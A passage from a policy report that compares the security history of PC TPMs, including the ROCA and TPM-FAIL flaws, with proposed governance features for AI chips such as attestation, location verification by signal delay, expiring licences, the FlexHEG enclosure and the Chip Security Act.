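Nemec and colleagues expected that many organizations would have to replace whole laptops, because TPMs often keep their code in permanent memory. Infineon released new firmware, but PC makers had to distribute it. Panasonic published its notice, *About security vulnerability of Infineon's TPM* (2017), on 26 October, more than eight months after Infineon learned of the flaw.

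The owner then had to take several steps:

1. Install a Windows update, which also recorded a warning in the system log if the TPM was vulnerable.
2. Suspend BitLocker.
3. Install the TPM firmware from the PC maker.
4. Clear the TPM and replace any login credentials that relied on it.

Microsoft's *Update Your Security Processor (TPM) Firmware* stresses that owners must clear the TPM after updating, because new firmware changes how the chip makes keys but does not fix the weak keys it has already made. Estonia knew how many cards it had repaired, but there seems to be no comparable count of repaired TPMs.

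Infineon also needed a new certificate for the repaired firmware. It got one around August 2017, about six months after the private warning and before the public knew about ROCA. Svenda and colleagues consider six months fast.

### Missing reference values and revocation data

Verifiers need reference values, which are known-good measurements to compare against. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors publish them. The security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that TPMs never had the impact their designers hoped for because nobody built a system to distribute these values and keep them current. It cites a December 2025 IDC survey in which 84 percent of IT leaders named checking attestations as their main difficulty in adopting protected computing environments.

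The variety of PCs makes verification harder. If a PC loads ten components at startup and each has five acceptable versions, there are 5^10, or almost 10 million, acceptable final register values. With the log of individual measurements, a verifier needs only 50 reference values, but ten companies may have to supply them. Apple avoids this problem in Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, because it controls the hardware and the software. It publishes every production version in a public log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match.

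Verifiers also need to know which keys and firmware versions to stop trusting. Keys weakened by ROCA were unusually easy to identify, because anyone could recognize one from its public half. Intel's repeated nonce bits leave no trace in the public key, so the verifier would have to know which firmware version produced each signature, which a TPM could not prove until recently.

Public records do not reliably show which products a flaw affects. The database entry for ROCA listed TPMs and laptops but left out the many affected smart cards. The original TPM-FAIL paper identified one Common Criteria certificate, while Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware. They recommend publishing the reason whenever a certificate ends early, and suggest an online validity check like the one for website certificates. But such a check depends on someone keeping it up to date.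 According to Unmitigated Risk, computers with known flaws in SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs, still counted as trusted months after disclosure.

### Attacks that nobody would notice

These studies count flaws that researchers found and reported, so they cannot show how often attackers have secretly broken TPMs. Checking signatures would not reveal a stolen key either, because a signature made with one looks the same as a signature made by the chip.

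Estonia knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because an attacker could have computed a key from public data without touching the card. Bernstein and Lange pointed out that the problem with Infineon's chips had been known since August 2016. A capable attacker could have spent more than a year developing the same attack before public disclosure.

To estimate how often AI chip owners cheat, a regulator would need evidence that does not depend on the chips' keys, such as findings from visits to randomly selected data centres.

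### What AI chips would need from the first day

Estonians wanted the repair because the flaw could have let someone impersonate them. But the owner of an AI chip may prefer to keep faulty firmware that allows false reports. The chip would therefore have to prove which version it is running and block a return to an older one, and verifiers would have to reject old versions after a deadline. An export authority would also need a way to suspend chips, because it might hesitate to revoke thousands of them at once, as the Estonian police did.

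The chip should include a second signature algorithm from the start, as Estonia's cards did. After a repair, it would also need a safe way to prove that its new keys are its own, since the owner might already have copied the old ones. A separate identity key could provide this proof if different code had generated it, as seems to have happened with Infineon's endorsement keys. If that key were also in doubt, somebody would have to inspect the chip in person.

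If an export authority requires a list of the code in each chip before licensing the chip, the designer should update that list with every firmware release. Every release should also include reference values. The update system should be able to repair all the chips at once. Outside researchers would also need chips to test. TPMScan was possible because volunteers already had TPMs in their PCs, but few people own an advanced AI chip. Designers could lend researchers cheap boards with the same security block, but would have to track the boards so that attackers could not practise on them.

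## AI chip mechanisms measured against the TPM

NVIDIA's newest AI chips can already do much of what a TPM does. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which most companies use to train and run AI models. Each contains a hardware root of trust, a protected circuit that holds the chip's private keys and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before it runs. This is stricter than a TPM, which would record altered firmware but not block it.

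The chip can also attest to its own configuration. NVIDIA uses this ability in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. NVIDIA describes a check that closely resembles a TPM quote:

1. The customer installs a program, the agent, on each server.
2. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings, and the chip signs them with a key that NVIDIA has certified.
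3. The agent sends the signed measurements to a verification service that NVIDIA runs.
4. The service compares them with reference values, which NVIDIA produces with every firmware version, and answers pass or fail.

The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it. Missing reference values have held back attestation on PCs, where many companies supply the startup code. NVIDIA avoids that problem because it makes both the chip and the firmware, but everyone who relies on the check has to trust NVIDIA. Intel's verification service can check the signed measurements itself instead of forwarding them to NVIDIA's service, but it still gets the reference values from NVIDIA.

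A pass means that the chip has approved firmware and settings, but does not show what work the chip is doing. The agent also records how heavily the GPUs are used, which a regulator might want to know. However, NVIDIA describes signatures only for the configuration measurements. The usage figures pass through open-source software on the customer's server, and a dishonest customer could alter that software.

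Only NVIDIA's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation in this service. The service can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot verify them through attestation. A rule that relied on its attestations would therefore miss several years of exports.

### Certificates for AI chips

NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence mentions no FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate. Announcements often leave certificates out, so the root of trust may still have one. A buyer would have to look up the exact chip and firmware version in the public registers.

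A certificate might not help a regulator much, because there seems to be no published protection profile for a location check, a licence or a usage meter on an AI chip, so laboratories have no agreed list of threats to test these features against.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a company rent a server without showing its data to the server's owner. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine, and the customer can ask for an attestation before sending any data. Intel's main version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a protected mode that works with both.

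The GPU's protected mode may be the most useful existing component for workload attestation, which needs a place on the owner's machine where software can measure the owner's work without interference. However, it depends on the server's main processor. Intel says that the processor's protected area establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between them. An attacker who compromises the processor can therefore undermine the GPU's attestation without touching the GPU.

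Researchers published three cheap attacks on these processors between October 2025 and September 2026.

| Attack | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | About $50 | Broke Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Extracted secrets, including attestation keys, from servers with the current type, DDR5 |
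| DDRop (September 2026) | Under $200 | Read and changed protected memory on an up-to-date Intel server with DDR5 |

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team, from three European universities and Google, also overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. The team demonstrated some other results, such as reading a victim's memory, only in the default mode of Intel's TDX.

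DDRop requires control of the server's software and a brief opportunity to insert a small circuit board. These requirements are substantial obstacles for a rogue technician at a cloud provider, but a server's owner meets both from the day it arrives. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, worth about $240,000 at $30,000 each, so a $200 board would add less than a tenth of a percent to its cost.

TEE.fail showed how such an attack can affect AI chips. Using attestation keys they had extracted from an Intel processor, the researchers could make AI work appear to be running in NVIDIA's protected mode when it was not.

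Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for confidential computing. That is defensible for a product meant mainly to protect cloud customers from malicious software and remote intruders. The TPM's designers made the same choice for version 1.2, but certified TPMs now have to resist a hostile user. A regulator who used confidential computing to check on a server's owner would be relying on protection that the makers have expressly excluded.

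### Measuring location by signal delay

The most developed proposal, location verification, needs less from the chip. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning, inventory software, mailed-in chips and video inspections all failed. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, CSET's term for using timed signals, passed.

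Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and a trusted server nearby times the chip's replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the chip had been moved to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, unless somebody has copied its key into a device in Johor.

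Location verification based on network delay can usually tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) for the best accuracy. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network equipment can add as much.

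Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will still be correct. The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap in November 2026 with rules on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

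The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and timed signals. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The result is strong within the model, but no simulation can establish how often smugglers would evade the signals.

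CSET concluded that the United States could deploy such a system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the system would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. It also concluded that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise said no one can know how much smuggling the system would deter.

The scale of chip smuggling is also uncertain. Tavenner quotes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Known cases set a minimum, and researchers have to guess how many went undetected.

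CSET wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, to let companies try different methods before it mandates any. One body should track where each chip is supposed to be, because a chip may pass through several owners. An independent, BIS-certified company should run the timing servers, so that a chip designer does not have to report on its own customers.

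### Licences that expire

A location check can help an investigator discover that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An expiring licence would disable the chip wherever it was. In CNAS's example design, a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip checks for up-to-date firmware and a valid licence, and blocks the chip from operating if either check fails.

Shorter licences limit how long smuggled chips work, but they make server failures more disruptive. If each licence lasts 30 days, a chip smuggled just after a renewal works for about another month. A one-day licence would cut that to a day. However, if the licensing server failed for a day, every chip on a one-day licence would stop, including those in hospitals and research institutes. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, the same failure would stop about one chip in 30.

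All the chips would also have to accept licences signed by the same authority or a small number of authorities. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to every smuggled chip without attacking the chips themselves.

CNAS suggests starting with a simple licence in the firmware and adding stronger hardware in later generations. An intermediate step would be a chip that permanently shows signs of tampering. This could deter an owner who admits inspectors and wants to appear honest. It would do little about one who openly refuses inspections, so CNAS proposes full tamper resistance as the eventual goal. It also proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips.

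### A sealed enclosure around the chip

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple went further in 2025 with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. They would put the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the AI chip and could block work that broke an agreed rule. The rules would be software, so the same hardware could enforce a limit on training one year and a required safety test the next.

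The enclosure would detect attempts to open it and respond, for example by disabling the chip or erasing the keys, as payment terminals do. The four authors also want the whole design to be open source so that governments that distrust one another can check it for hidden functions.

FlexHEG would address two weaknesses of the TPM. The guarantee processor could observe the work directly, whereas a TPM signs whatever measurements the computer sends. The enclosure would also protect the connections around the chip, where attackers have read disk keys and where DDRop places its board.

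An enclosure for an AI chip is much harder to engineer than one for a payment terminal. A leading AI chip gives off about a kilowatt of heat, which the enclosure must let out without creating an opening for an attacker. Data also has to pass through the enclosure at very high speed, since companies train large models on thousands of linked chips.

False alarms could also be expensive. As a hypothetical example, if the enclosure wrongly disabled 1% of chips each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce that loss but make it easier for an attacker to tamper with a chip undetected.

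### How the TPM and an AI chip differ

| | TPM in a PC | Governance feature on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | Malware or a thief; the owner in a few cases, such as games | The owner, possibly with a government's help |
| What a break is worth | The data on a laptop, or an advantage in a game | Unrestricted use of a chip worth about $30,000, times the number of chips |
| Number of units | More than a billion | Millions |
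| Place in the package | A separate chip, or part of the main processor or chipset | Probably a block on the AI chip, or a second processor beside it |
| Cooling | Needs none of its own | About a kilowatt of heat has to leave the package |
| Links | One slow connection | Links that carry more than a terabyte a second |
| Reports or enforces | Reports, and withholds keys | Location checks report; licences and FlexHEG enforce |
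| Who demands it | Microsoft, the Defense Department, game publishers | Mostly governments; NVIDIA, for some customers |

Some of these differences favour the AI chip. The TPM's designers had about a dollar to spend on each module, whereas a $50 security block would add less than 0.2 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip. A block on the same silicon as the processor has no exposed wires between the two. Inspectors could not check a billion PCs, but they can visit the large data centres where AI chips tend to sit.

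The value of breaking a chip's security matters more. At $30,000 each, the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate would be worth about $13.5 billion. A group that controlled 10,000 chips could spend $3 million on a laboratory and add only 1 percent to its costs. That budget is hundreds of times the roughly €10,000 cost of Roche's basic setup for extracting keys from Infineon chips.

The difference in the enforcement row means that a mistake by an AI chip could do an honest owner more harm than a mistake by a TPM. If a TPM reports wrongly, a player may be shut out of a game or a user may have to type in a recovery key, whereas a faulty licence check on an AI chip could idle a data centre.

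### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. According to Legis1, the Chip Security Act was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 and has the backing of 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, starting with location verification within 180 days of enactment.

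The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft from July 2025, would let companies comply through regular audits at the customer's site, timed signals to a trusted server, or other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves. A company headquartered in the United States could also certify that it still had all its chips under secure control. Much of this requires nothing new on the chip, and none of the listed methods would switch a chip off.

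The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the office of its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga (*UNANIMOUS*). In a March 2026 release, the committee linked the bill to the Trump administration's AI plan and credited the administration's technical help and feedback from industry. By July, Senator Banks' office expected the Senate to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

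Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed that plan on 3 December 2026. Politico called this the first sign of his support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan and that congressional leaders could release the defence bill within days. The chip bill was not yet law on 4 December. Faisal says it would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it still seems to let companies choose.

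Supporters of location checks begin by arguing that current enforcement is weak. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complains that the United States does not know where its most important chips go. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who disagrees with Heritage on most questions, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. A check accurate to within 20 miles would usually be good enough for both purposes.

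Critics worry about what else the feature could do. In the law journal note *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) accepts that the bill may be well meant but criticises it on cybersecurity grounds. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers in Malaysia for an American company, raised practical objections. He told Martin that he understood the need to stop smugglers, but that customers who had already passed background checks were facing a new layer of compliance. He feared that the remote access rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

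### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a related letter, technology and chip trade groups argued that the methods needed years of further review and should be validated at global scale before the law took effect.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that this condition is impossible to meet, because nobody can validate a system at global scale before deploying it. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet uses a similar system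 to track its own AI chips across its data centres and guard against theft.

In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, described private talks with NVIDIA to MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

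Foster has designed computer chips and can probably judge such an answer, but he is also campaigning for the bill, and his is the only account of the talks. NVIDIA's actions later that month make his account more plausible.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The prototypes show that a chip can sign a challenge and that a server can time the reply, which was never much in doubt. Alphabet's system shows that a company can do this across many data centres, but Alphabet is tracking its own property. Neither shows that the method works against an owner who is trying to defeat it, so the association is right that this part is untested. The Action Fund is also right that waiting for a global test would mean waiting forever. CSET's trial period, in which companies use different methods before BIS settles on one, would partly address both complaints.

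### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a control for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared such a control to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

Its historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and people distrusted it because of the government access.

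The comparison with the Clipper chip fits some proposals better than others. A location check does not let the government read the user's data or stop the chip. An expiring licence does not expose data either, but it relies on a central secret whose theft would affect every device, which was also the Clipper chip's worst feature. CNAS says its design needs no secret monitoring or back doors, and a licence that the buyer knows about is not a secret back door. That answers the objection about consent, but not the one about a single point of failure.

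NVIDIA also distinguished between hardware controls and optional software. It argued that features like a phone's remote wipe were acceptable because the user controls them. In December 2025 it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, an "opt-in" service that customers would install themselves. NVIDIA said the software could read data but not change a GPU's settings, and that the chips contained no tracking hardware.

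Less than a year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that BIS audits will use the records. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software checks location partly by measuring communication delay.

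The announcement came days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about smuggling. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no starting date, did not list the chips covered, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. One penalty may be commercial, since cloud providers must reportedly join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

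Schoen predicted this pattern for PCs in 2003, arguing that attestation would be voluntary only until someone with bargaining power demanded it. Microsoft did not require PCs to have an enabled TPM until 2016. NVIDIA moved from opt-in to compulsory in under 12 months, although only for one group of customers. Much as Schoen's argument would suggest, Rudometkin said his company would certainly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs.

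The requirement may do more to keep honest companies compliant than to catch smugglers. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, all held by customers who installed the agent, and a smuggler will not install it. The service could still help if NVIDIA compared its list of sold chips with the chips that report and asked buyers about the rest. NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which would check the reports against evidence that doesn't come from the chip.

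Foster wants to go beyond reporting. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified licence before it can connect. This requirement would be much closer to what NVIDIA calls a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act.

### China's questions about the H20

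China objected before any of these features existed. At the end of July 2025, its cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible back doors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 contained any.

NVIDIA's August statement was partly a reply to this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the statement's author, chief security officer David Reber Jr., as trying to reassure regulators and the public. A company can offer little more than a denial in such a case, since nobody can prove from the outside that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. Reports of NVIDIA's later software revived the question in December,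 when Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear whether NVIDIA could remotely disable a chip in a prohibited region.

The Chinese complaint and the American proposals rest on the same fact, that whoever controls a chip's firmware and keys has some power over the chip's owner. American officials want to use that power against smugglers, while Chinese officials fear it will be used against Chinese companies. FlexHEG's open design was meant to ease such fears by letting both governments inspect the device, though each would still have to verify that the chips it received matched the published design.

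NVIDIA now has less to lose in China, and Faisal reports that it has told investors to expect no revenue there. The chips that would carry the new features are going to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, whose governments can also ask who can switch the chips off.
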